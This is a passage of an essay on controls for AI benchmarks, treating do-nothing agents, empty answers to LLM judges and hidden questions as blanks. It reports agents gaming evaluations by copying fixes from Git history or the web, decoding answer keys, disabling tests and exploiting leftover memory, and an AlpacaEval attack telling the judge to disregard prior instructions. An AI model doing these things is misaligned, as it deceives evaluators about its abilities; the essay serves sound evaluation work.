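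*SABER* (2025) examined records of three models working on τ-bench and separated actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking, from actions that only look something up. Each additional deviation from the correct number of changing actions cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on the airline tasks, depending on the model, and by 87% to 96% on the retail tasks. One such deviation would reduce an even chance of passing an airline task to between 7% and 31%. When a task requires no changes, any change is a deviation.

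A better equation needs a second unknown. Let q be the share of the 19 free tasks that the model also passes:

score = bq + (1 − b)p

With a score of 0.35, p is about 1% if q is 90%, 26% if q is 50%, and 56% if q is 0%. The two totals therefore can't show whether GPT-4o failed nearly every task that needed action, or completed more than half of them while mishandling every forbidden request.

### How far above 38% a score has to be

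Suppose a newer agent scores 45%. Currie's decision threshold needs a standard deviation for the blank, which here has to come from the choice of tasks, since the empty agent never varies. If the designers had happened to write a few more forbidden requests, the empty agent would have scored higher. Treating the 50 tasks as independent draws from a large pool gives

σ = √(0.38 × 0.62 / 50) ≈ 0.069

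The threshold of 2.33σ is then about 0.16. An agent would have to score 54%, or 27 tasks out of 50, before an evaluator could say it had beaten doing nothing. The 45% is too low, and so is the 42% for GPT-4o on the leaderboard in Sierra's *tau-bench* code repository, which is higher than the figure Zhu and colleagues used.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the two agents as if each had faced its own random set of 50 tasks. They face the same 50, so an unusual number of forbidden requests affects both. An evaluator can therefore compare the agents task by task and count only the tasks on which they disagree. Suppose an agent passes the 19 free tasks and five more. All five disagreements are in its favour, which would happen once in 32 times if each were equally likely to go either way. By this test 24 passes are enough, three fewer than before.

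It is more informative still to stop comparing totals. Here are two invented agents with the same score:

| Agent | Passes among the 19 tasks that inaction passes | Passes among the 31 tasks that inaction fails | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 19 | 0 | 38% |
| Agent A | 17 | 1 | 36% |
| Agent B | 5 | 13 | 36% |

Agent A is almost indistinguishable from an agent that has crashed. Agent B completes 42% of the tasks that need action, but makes a change it shouldn't, or misses something else, on 14 of the 19 free tasks. An airline would want to know about both Agent B's successes and its failures, but the subtraction formula gives each agent −3%.

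The empty agent always scores zero on the 31 tasks, so no pass on them can be due to inaction. A pass could still come from a strategy nearly as empty, since the agent that replied with all its data passed one of these tasks. A careful evaluator would therefore run that agent as a second blank and set aside the tasks it passes too. Because the sample is small, Agent B's 42% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points as an estimate for new tasks of the same kind.

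Mizuike and Pinta's rule of thumb was that a blank should be at most a tenth of the amount being measured. The blank for the retail tasks is 6%, so any agent that scores 60% or more would meet the rule. No agent could meet it on the airline tasks, where the blank is 38% and the required score would be 380%.

### What later versions changed

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer's actions as well as take its own. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added a banking domain and voice calls, and corrected the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. The corrections removed wrong expected actions and ambiguities, and tightened the evaluation criteria. Many of them came from τ²-Bench Verified, an audit by Amazon, and others came from users, including Anthropic.

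It is less clear whether an empty agent still passes. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), passing a τ²-bench airline or retail task depends on two checks, one of which is that the agent has conveyed all the essential information, such as an explanation of the policy. An empty agent would fail every task that lists such information. *MAD-OPD* (2026) used a release with more than 75 fixes to the same two domains, but describes the grading as an exact match with the correct final database. Under that grading, an empty agent would still pass every task where the request is forbidden. Sierra's announcement doesn't give a score for an empty agent, although one very cheap run would show whether it passes.

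Princeton researchers instead dropped 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because they had found problems in them, such as answer keys that require cancellations the policy forbids. Agents on their leaderboard score between 32.1% and 83.1% on the remaining 26 tasks. The researchers don't list passing through inaction among their reasons for dropping a task, so an agent that does nothing could pass as many as 19 of the 26. Its score could be anything from 0 to 73%, and nobody can interpret the lower half of the leaderboard with confidence without knowing that score. Evaluators who edit a benchmark have to rerun the do-nothing agent, just as a laboratory that changes its acid has to rerun its blanks.

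### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The empty-agent test was part of a wider review by Zhu and colleagues. They collected 17 agent benchmarks that major AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025, along with published complaints about them, and drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has three parts. For *task validity*, developers check that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. For *outcome validity*, they check that the grading is correct. The third part covers what they report.

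Several items correspond to chemical controls. Developers should clear all data left by one task before starting the next, to prevent carryover, and keep the correct answers where the agent can't reach them. They should also supply a reference solution that runs automatically and publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues then assessed ten of the benchmarks in detail. Six had something that could serve as a reference solution. Only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, came with results for a trivial agent, in this case a search engine. So developers were far more likely to confirm that correct work could pass than that doing nothing would fail.

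τ-bench shows why they need to do both. It had a reference solution for its tasks, and that solution could not have exposed the free passes. The correct response to a forbidden request leaves the database alone, exactly as an empty response does, and both pass.

The checklist is better as a list of things to try than as a scoring system. Every item is worth one point, however serious the fault. On the website for *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, τ-bench has full marks for task validity, half marks for outcome validity and fourth place overall, although the paper cites its do-nothing score of 38% as an example of failed task validity. The marking is also inconsistent. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, lost the point for freedom from implementation bugs because a do-nothing agent could pass 4.4% of its tasks, but τ-bench kept that point with a do-nothing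 score more than eight times as high, though it lost other points for the same fault.

The checklist also sets no limit on what the trivial agent may score. A developer earns the point by publishing the number. Zhu and colleagues do give an example of a good result in their sample report for BIRD, a benchmark in which an AI turns questions into database queries. The do-nothing agent scores 0% on it.

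### Two faults in CVE-Bench that an idle agent would miss

Zhu and several co-authors had also built CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications through real, known weaknesses. They used the checklist to revise it and found two faults in the grading.

One involved time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker slips a command into a database query that makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is true. A slow reply confirms the guess, and after many guesses the attacker can read the data. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP. But the log records a query's text whether or not the database carries out the command, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query. This flaw raised measured performance by 32.5%.

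The other fault concerned attacks that trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server. The agent could do so directly, without attacking the application, because it was on the same internal network. Zhu and colleagues noticed this when agents kept passing in trial runs. After they blocked direct requests, success rates fell by 10%. Overall, the revisions removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points, which cybersecurity experts confirmed.

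A do-nothing agent would have scored zero on both kinds of attack, since it sends no queries and contacts no servers. As a blank, it has the same flaw as the water in the FDA's grinder, which is too gentle on the equipment. A suitable blank would have to do something that resembles an attack but has no chance of working, such as sending a harmless query containing the word SLEEP or opening the forbidden server's address directly. In general, evaluators can make such a blank by finding out which trace the grader checks for and writing an agent that leaves that trace without doing the work. Writing one for each grader takes some thought, whereas the same do-nothing agent can be run against any grader, which may be why evaluators tend to use it.

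### Empty answers that graders accepted

WebArena's 4.4% has a different cause from the free passes on τ-bench. Some WebArena questions have no answer, so their answer key reads "N/A". The language model that grades responses accepted an empty reply as equivalent to "N/A", even though an empty reply doesn't tell the user that no answer exists. At 4.4%, the effect on rankings is small unless two agents have close scores, but it favours agents that crash or give up over agents that attempt an answer and get it wrong.

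*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an even plainer case. Shao, Chen and colleagues audited 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks, looking for unearned scores. In one record, from WildClawBench, the task was to summarise a chapter of a book. The agent opened the chapter and then stopped without writing anything. The harness's validity check marked the empty submission invalid, and the harness then gave it a perfect score.

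Shao and colleagues measure such errors as the score an agent got minus the score it would have got without the unintended shortcut. When they rescored the submission with the validity check enforced, the gap was 1.00, the largest possible. They also note that the agent had no part in the error, since it hadn't tried to fool anyone. Their audit can't show how common this is, because they picked the 105 WildClawBench records that already looked suspicious. They found some form of unearned credit in six of them.

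No correction could recover a meaningful score from that task. If the blank score b is 1, the share left to measure, 1 − b, is zero, and solving for p means dividing zero by zero. Some of the free passes on τ-bench arguably reward the right outcome, but an empty summary is clearly wrong. A single run with a do-nothing agent would probably have exposed the fault in the summary task before anyone tested a model on it.

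### Running both controls on every task

Some evaluation software makes such runs easy. Harbor is a harness for Terminal-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. It comes with an agent called nop, which does nothing, and another called oracle, which runs the reference solution. On every task, nop should fail and oracle should pass. If either doesn't, the task's author fixes the problem before anyone scores a model, so there is no blank left to subtract.

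The gate checks each task separately, so it also shows which tasks have problems, which a total does not. If nop passes, the task gives credit for doing nothing, and if oracle fails, either the task or its reference solution is broken. A total of 38% would have raised the same questions about τ-bench, but the author would still have had to find the 19 tasks.

A task can pass the gate and still be flawed. Shao and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent must write a program that fights other programs. The grader ran 100 rounds against each opponent and let the program's memory persist between rounds. One agent wrote a program that tried two stock strategies in the early rounds, remembered which one had won and used it from then on. The agent was responding to how the grader ran the rounds, and an idle agent and a reference solution could both behave as they should without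 revealing this problem.

### When doing nothing is right

A strict gate would have removed the 19 tasks from τ-bench because nop and oracle would both pass them. That would make the benchmark worse, because refusing forbidden requests is part of an airline agent's job, and without those tasks an agent that granted every request would lose no points for it. One could even argue that the empty agent's 38% score isn't an error. GPT-4o made changes that the policy forbade, the empty agent made none, and an airline might well prefer an agent that does nothing to one that gives away refunds.

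That is a fair defence of the tasks, and even of the comparison as far as it concerns unauthorised changes, but it doesn't justify using the total score to measure how well an agent serves customers. A chemist who finds no copper in a sample would also test a portion spiked with copper, to check that the instrument can detect it.

An evaluator can do the same by writing tasks in pairs. The customer who booked at 18:00 and the one who booked at 14:00 make identical requests, and only the booking time differs. If the agent gets credit only for handling both correctly, an agent that does nothing scores zero, and so does one that always cancels. An agent that guessed at random between cancelling and refusing would pass a quarter of the pairs, so the evaluator would have to set the blank at 25% or write tasks in groups of three or four.

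Another remedy is to grade the refusal itself. No agent can know when the customer booked without looking up the reservation, so the grader could require that look-up and a message giving the reason for refusing. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring the process as well as the outcome in this way. However, a grader that requires particular steps can fail an agent that took a sensible route the grader's author hadn't thought of. If a message is required, the agent that replies with everything it can find could also pass again, because its reply is likely to include the required words. The evaluator would need to run that agent as a blank too.

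## Graders given empty answers, models given missing questions

A do-nothing agent runs through the whole harness, so if it earns points, its score alone doesn't show which part of the harness awarded them. Two narrower blanks help locate the source. In one, the evaluator gives the grader an empty answer, much as a chemist measures the reagents on their own. In the other, the evaluator runs the model and grader as usual but removes something the task should require, such as the question or the picture. This is closer to a sample blank, which contains everything in the sample except the analyte.

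The first blank matters most when the grader is a language model, which researchers call a judge. A judge can grade essays and proofs that no simple rule could handle. But nobody wrote the rules it decides by, so evaluators have to test how it grades an empty answer.

### Constant answers on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval 2.0 tests chatbots on 805 instructions. For each one, a 2023 version of GPT-4 compares the chatbot's answer with a reference answer and picks the better one. The chatbot's score is its win rate. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered "null models", which return the same text whatever the instruction. Some of these texts were sales pitches, such as an assurance that the answer met every criterion. The sales pitches won less than 1% of comparisons, which is an excellent blank reading.

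Zheng and colleagues then wrote a constant answer that attacked the judge's prompt. It copied the prompt's layout and contained an order for the judge to disregard what came before, a fake instruction to output nothing, and two empty answers to that instruction. The judge tended to pick the first empty answer, which the fake layout credited to the null model. This text won 76.8% of the time after AlpacaEval's correction for length. Adding a prefix found by automated search raised the win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified chatbot at the time. The same method also beat the best verified entries on two similar tests, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench.

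All these answers are equally empty, but only the 1% result works like a chemist's blank. A chemist who tried thousands of additives until one set off the detector would learn how to fool the detector, but very little about ordinary contamination. The 86.5% is likewise a result about security, which matters if entrants have a reason to cheat, but nobody should subtract it from an honest model's score.

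### A single blank space

Judges also accept empty answers that nobody designed to fool them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues came across the problem while training a model on rewards from a judge (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The model stopped solving problems and wrote only short openers such as "Solution", because the judge kept accepting them. The judge's task was easy, since it was given the question and the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched that answer.

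Zhao and colleagues then gave various judges ten responses with no content, on five sets of questions. The responses were a single space, three punctuation marks and six openers, including "Solution" in four languages. The space is the closest to a true blank. The openers are slightly less neutral, because training had pushed a model towards whatever the judge would pass.

| Judge | Accepts a single space, MATH questions | Average, all responses and question sets | Worst case |
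|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.4% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.7% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM 7B (the repaired judge) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These models are old, and their rates don't carry over to current ones, but the variation between question sets still matters. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a single space as an answer on 57.7% of the MATH questions and on none of the questions in a general-knowledge set, so an evaluator has to run the blank on the same questions as the evaluation.

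The same judges agreed well with people, which is the usual check. Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.88 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ordinary samples contain few blank answers, so a judge can grade them well and still accept a blank space most of the time.

To make the repaired judge, Zhao and colleagues had a model write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them all as incorrect. They added these to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and trained Qwen2.5 7B on the combined set. Its average false-positive rate fell from 12.6% to 0.1%. However, other researchers had already trained the same base model on the 160,000 ordinary answers alone, and their judge averaged 1.1%. So most of the improvement probably came from training on ordinary answers, and the truncated ones mainly helped by lowering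 the worst-case rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. The repaired judge agreed with people about as well as the other judge did.

An easier remedy is to hide the question from the judge and show it only the response and the correct answer. For Qwen2.5 72B, this cut the false positive rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge given the question solves it, then credits the response with the judge's own solution. On more open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often can't grade answers to such questions without seeing the questions.

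### Newer judges, and whether anyone checks them

Some judges still give high marks to empty answers. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) used three judges to mark mathematical proofs out of 7. Some of the proofs contained no mathematics because the model had only copied out the prompt repeatedly. One judge, Nemotron, gave such a proof 7 out of 7 five times in a row and praised its handling of the orthocentre. The other two judges, both versions of Gemini, mostly gave these proofs zero.

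Marking the proof five times with the same judge didn't reveal the error, just as repeat measurements in one laboratory don't reveal copper in its water. The other judges' marks showed the error, but averaging the three marks still gave the empty proof more than 2 points.

Mahdavi and colleagues had validated this panel on 90 proofs marked by people, none of them empty, and its average correlated well with the human marks (0.80). They then added a rule that drops Nemotron's mark when it is the highest and the three marks differ by at least four points. The rule applied to 53 of 7,199 attempts and lowered the correlation on the 90 proofs to 0.77. They reasonably accepted the lower correlation because the 90 proofs couldn't show the rule's benefit.

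Empty answers and ordinary ones also need separate tallies. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges two identical answers and counted how often the judge picked a winner instead of a tie. The title refers to the small current that light detectors produce even in the dark. Llama 3.1 8B never picked a winner in 40 trials with ordinary text, but it picked one in all 40 trials with empty answers and all 40 with answers made of spaces. Pooling the three conditions gives a false-preference rate of 67%, which hides the difference between ordinary and blank answers.

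Usami and colleagues also gave the judges pairs in which one answer was known to be better. These pairs serve as a spike, which is needed because a judge that always declares a tie would pass the test with identical answers. Qwen2.5 32B named no false winners among 102 identical pairs under either neutral or strict instructions. When one answer was better, it picked that answer 82% of the time under neutral instructions but only 59% under strict ones.

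Nobody seems to have counted how many evaluators give their judges empty answers, but the available evidence suggests that it isn't routine. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) says that researchers typically compare a judge with a smaller sample of human scores, report the agreement, and then treat the judge's scores as human scores. Arawjo finds that this produces false conclusions even when agreement is high.

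Some evaluators do more. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, checked its judge's output format, compared the judge's verdicts with people's and ran targeted stress tests. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) used answers assembled from known parts, some of them wrong and others left empty. Claude Haiku 4.5 misjudged 4.7% of the parts, mostly by accepting ones it should have rejected.

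*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested judges for an AI dental coach. In four of six conditions, GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions. Every response may have deserved full marks, but a judge that had stopped distinguishing good responses from bad ones would give the same scores. Including a few empty answers would show which explanation is correct.

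The closest match to a chemist's protocol is *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026), in which a chemist compares checking an AI evaluator to calibrating a melting-point apparatus. Lavinda gave ChatGPT a sound laboratory report and five versions that each contained a deliberate error. ChatGPT caught three of the errors at first, and all five once the user mentioned that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. It also raised speculative doubts about the sound report. The faulty reports are a harder test than blanks because nearly everything in them is right, so a judge that rejects every empty answer might still miss the errors.

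### A law exam without the questions

The second kind of blank tests the task rather than the grader, which is usually a simple answer key. If a model can pick the right option without seeing the question, a high score is weak evidence that it can answer the question.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal-court judges. The models saw only the options, and random guessing would score 25%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3%. To remove items that could be answered without the question, Ovcharov had Haiku attempt each item eight times with the options in random orders and discarded any it got right five or more times. A pure guesser would do that on only 2.7% of items. Haiku scored 20.4% on the 8,128 items that remained.

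Stronger models could still answer many of the cleaned items with the questions hidden. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% this way, compared with 95.8% on a sample of 400 of the items with the questions shown. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0% with the questions hidden, while most of the other models were close to chance. Even if one model scores close to chance on a blank, a better model may still score well above it, so evaluators have to run the blank again for each new model.

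A model can also score above 25% by favoring one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it answered A on 92% of items, and A was correct on 29% of them. To remove this effect, Ovcharov moved the correct option to each of the four positions in turn and averaged the scores. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the correct option in a given position equals how often it picks that position. Those four rates add up to 100%, so their average is exactly 25%, however uneven they are. Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% with the correct option first and 65% with it last, and averaged about 36%. The 11 points above chance must come from the content of the options.

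In one item, the options include "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions", which look nearly the same in Ukrainian. Only the first is a phrase from the Civil Code, so someone who knows the code can spot the answer without the question. Ovcharov ran the same test on LEXam, another law benchmark, and models scored at chance. LEXam's options read like "i and iii" and refer to statements in the question.

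The models could also have memorised the exam, which has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid a wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it word for word, since they couldn't work out its wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close on 8.6% of the items, so it had probably seen some of them, but it was no better at answering those items blind.

Evaluators can also remove the options and keep the question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) did this for 850 pairs of answers about the news. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

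### Visual questions without the picture

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave models questions about pictures and left out the pictures without mentioning it. The models often described the missing picture in detail and answered anyway. These are the results on MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 questions from 30 academic subjects, which Asadi and colleagues describe as having four options each:

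| Model | Without pictures | With pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45% | 81% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 68% |

MMMU-Pro had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, so this is another filter that was no longer adequate for later models. The model that scored highest with the pictures also scored lowest without them, which a leaderboard of ordinary scores would not show.

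The size of the problem varies a lot by subject. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), including the picture raised scores by 1 to 77 percentage points. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading models that were given the X-rays and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

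How the evaluator removes the picture affects the result. On all three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues tried, GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt said the picture was missing and asked it to guess than when the picture was removed without comment. Removing the picture without comment is the better blank because it leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged, though a model that notices the picture is missing and declines to answer can score below chance.

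Asadi and colleagues propose discarding every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the picture. With three models, this left 428 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions. Lucky guesses account for much of this loss. If three models guessed independently on a sound four-option test, they would all miss a given question with probability (3/4)³, or 42%, so the rule would discard 58% of the test. Ovcharov largely avoids this problem by using eight attempts per item.

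### Why neither 30 nor 45 points is the answer

Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-choice test and 40% on the same test with the questions hidden. Random guessing would average 25%. We could credit the model with the 30 points it gains from seeing the questions, or with the 45 points it scores above chance.

A test of 100 four-option questions shows what is wrong with both, assuming that the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. With the questions hidden, a score of 40% means that it picks out 20 answers from the options and guesses the other 80, getting 20 of those right. With the questions shown, 70% means that it knows 60 answers and guesses 40, getting 10 right. If it still knows the first 20, seeing the questions has given it 40 more answers. The 30-point difference understates this gain because the model guessed less often and so got 10 fewer answers right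 by luck. The 45-point margin over chance overstates it because it includes credit for answers that the model could pick without the questions.

Even 40 isn't necessarily the model's ability. If the model found the other 20 answers through a flaw in the options, such as the correct answer always being the longest, 40 may be right. If it found them because it knows the subject, 60 is fairer. A model might also exploit the flaw only when the question is missing, and read the question when it is there. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the same point about pictures, that a model's output alone can't show whether it used the picture it was given.

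One control is to give the model a question that doesn't belong to the options, as *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) does. A model that reads the question should then score at chance. If the model in the example still scored 40%, it would be choosing based on the options even when given a question.

### When a model works out the missing question

Picking the right answer without seeing the question can take skill. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. They also read the reasoning from three of the models. Some of it relied on shallow tricks, but much of it recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the question. When a model guessed at the hidden question, its guess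 matched the real one in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of the cases it answered incorrectly.

Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence. An extra run can test directly whether the model inferred the missing question or followed a cue in the options. The evaluator keeps the question hidden and rewrites the options so that the suspected cue points to a wrong one. The model should still answer correctly if it infers the question, but not if it follows the cue.

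In an example from Balepur and colleagues, the hidden question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, reasoning that it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model switched to the glass bottle as the new odd one out, so it had been following a cue.

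An evaluator would need to do this for many questions, because a rewrite can also make the hidden question harder to infer. A rewrite can also introduce a new cue. When Ovcharov rewrote the wrong options in the law exam, accuracy with the questions hidden fell to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The options still contained a cue, since a model could now beat chance by avoiding the ones that looked right.

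## Answers the model can find in the test environment

An agent can sometimes pass a task by finding the answer on its test machine or on the web. An empty response or a do-nothing agent can't reveal this, because neither looks for anything. An evaluator needs a control that tries to pass in the real test environment, similar to the field blank that chemists take to the sampling site with their sample bottles.

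### Fixes left in the repository

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, consists of bugs that programmers reported in open-source software and later fixed. The agent gets the bug report and a copy of the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its repaired code passes unit tests, which are small programs that check how the code behaves.

The code comes as a Git repository, which stores each saved version of the project as a commit, along with a record of what changed. Git can show the agent the old code while later commits, including the one with the fix, are still on the disk. The agent can then search the history for words from the bug report and copy the fix. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) shows the commands that Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor, used to do this. The model read the commit that fixed the bug and had Git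 apply it, so it never had to work out what was wrong with the code.

The same leak seems to have affected published results for another coding model, IQuest-Coder. According to Hacker News commenters denysvitali, s-macke and sabareesh, its developers hadn't cleaned the Git folder before running SWE-bench Verified, and the model looked up later commits that contained the fixes. A forum thread is weak evidence for this. The developers had published the records of their runs, which one commenter took as a reason to assume an honest oversight.

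Evaluators could catch this leak without running a model. A short program can list every commit in the test environment, including any that no branch refers to, and compare their dates with the date of the bug report. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes the simple remedy of deleting all history after the report and allowing no network access. SWE-bench's developers now remove later history too, but Jain notes that Cursor's copies of the test environments predated that change.

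An answer available in the test environment doesn't always raise a model's score. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own records for this leak in 2025 and found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at later commits in some runs, but had never read the fix for the bug it was working on. Shao and colleagues therefore want an audit to establish separately that the environment exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that using it earned credit.

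A single stray file can also contain the answer. CAISI found that agents had discovered the solution to a hacking challenge in a configuration file included by accident.

### Leftovers in memory

KernelBench tests whether models can write fast kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics processors. The grader compares a kernel's output with the output of a reference version. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that did no calculation but passed because the grader read their output from memory that still held the reference version's correct answer.

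Reference output left in memory is a form of carryover, which chemists look for by running pure solvent straight after a strong sample. The equivalent check is to run a kernel that writes nothing straight after the reference and see whether it passes. It has to run second, because the same kernel would fail if it ran first. An empty file would fail in either position, since it contains no kernel to run. Once evaluators know about the fault, they can overwrite the memory with obviously wrong values before each kernel runs.

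Stanford Scaling Intelligence also recommends comparing a kernel's speed with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second in the number format used, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that appears to finish sooner can't have done the work. The known decay rate of uranium gave Patterson's fellow geochemists a similar check, but evaluators of most other skills have no comparable one.

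State can also persist between calls to a neural network. METR, which evaluates AI models, flagged KernelBench tasks with this problem. The benchmark's developers removed the hidden storage, and each call now receives its starting state explicitly.

In CoreWars, the Terminal-Bench task in which programs fight one another, information carried over between rounds of grading. Shao and colleagues describe a program that remembered which strategy had won earlier rounds. Giving the agent a fresh machine wouldn't have prevented this, because the memory built up after the agent had finished. To measure how much the memory affected the score, the evaluator would have to grade the same program twice, once with its memory intact and once with the memory cleared before every round. Whether the carryover counts as an error depends on whether the task's author meant programs to learn between rounds.

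Evaluators also have to recheck for leaks after they fix one. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that work over several sessions, had an earlier leak and no longer relied on a data field reading "0 contamination". Two audits of the boundary around the agent's machine found no evidence that the agent had read hidden benchmark files. However, the reference solutions were still on the host computer, so a later change made for debugging could expose them again. The agent's machine also had network access, which it needed to call the model.

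### Answers on the web

Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. The agent has to break into a system or examine files to find a secret string, called a flag, and submit it. Many of the original competitors published walkthroughs. In one of CAISI's runs, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the flag's format and submitted what it found.

Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the review for CAISI, report the share of runs that passed in unintended ways. An AI tool searched the records for these cases, and people checked the ones it found. The tool may have missed some, so the figures are lower bounds.

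| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

These averages combine models that behaved differently. Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench tasks, and both cases of reading newer code came from o3, making up 0.4% of its runs. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newest models, found answers online. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

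A model that reads a walkthrough may not have broken any rule it was given. In its *Background* section, CAISI therefore defines cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, regardless of what the model understood. It also points out that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

The same section reports that Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models using search tools to look up benchmark answers. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. How much such a fall matters depends on how many questions it affects. If it affected only 3% of a test's questions, the total score would drop by less than half a percentage point.

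*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites a study in which web search raised an agent's score on hacking challenges from 12.59% to 24.07%. Several of the flags came from published solutions, but the agent could also have used the web legitimately, to learn a technique. The two scores don't distinguish these uses, so someone has to read the individual records.

Jain had an AI auditor read 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, working on SWE-bench Pro, another test built from old bugs. In 57% of the runs, the model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the Git history. Of the successful runs, 63% relied on a retrieved fix.

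One agent in Jain's study tried to reproduce a 2019 bug with a copy of the software already installed on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem, so it looked for the fix.

Models now seem to routinely take unintended routes in tests of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

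BrowseComp is a harder case because it tests the ability to search the web. Its 1,266 questions have answers that are difficult to find. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour on it. The model sometimes worked out which benchmark a question came from, then tried to find the answer key online and decode it. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures.

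The web can also carry material from one run to the next. If a website turns visitors' search terms into public pages, an agent's queries may stay online, where a later agent working on the same question can find them. Resetting the test machine wouldn't remove those pages.

### How much the lookups add to a score

Marking every looked-up answer wrong can understate a model's score, because the model may have been able to find some of those answers honestly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a better detection method flagged 11 BrowseComp answers from a multi-agent setup. Anthropic blocked the pages that leaked the answers and reran those questions. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to 85.94%, a drop more than three times as large.

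For a single agent, Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning them. That is quicker and makes little difference with three answers, but it assumes that the model would have failed every time. Patterson and Settle's tuna example had a similar problem, since subtracting the full amount of lead contributed by each source removed more than had reached the instrument.

Jain's results suggest a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Cursor built a stricter harness that replaced each repository's history with a single commit and restored the original history only for grading. It also blocked network access except to a list of sites that supply software packages. With this harness, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

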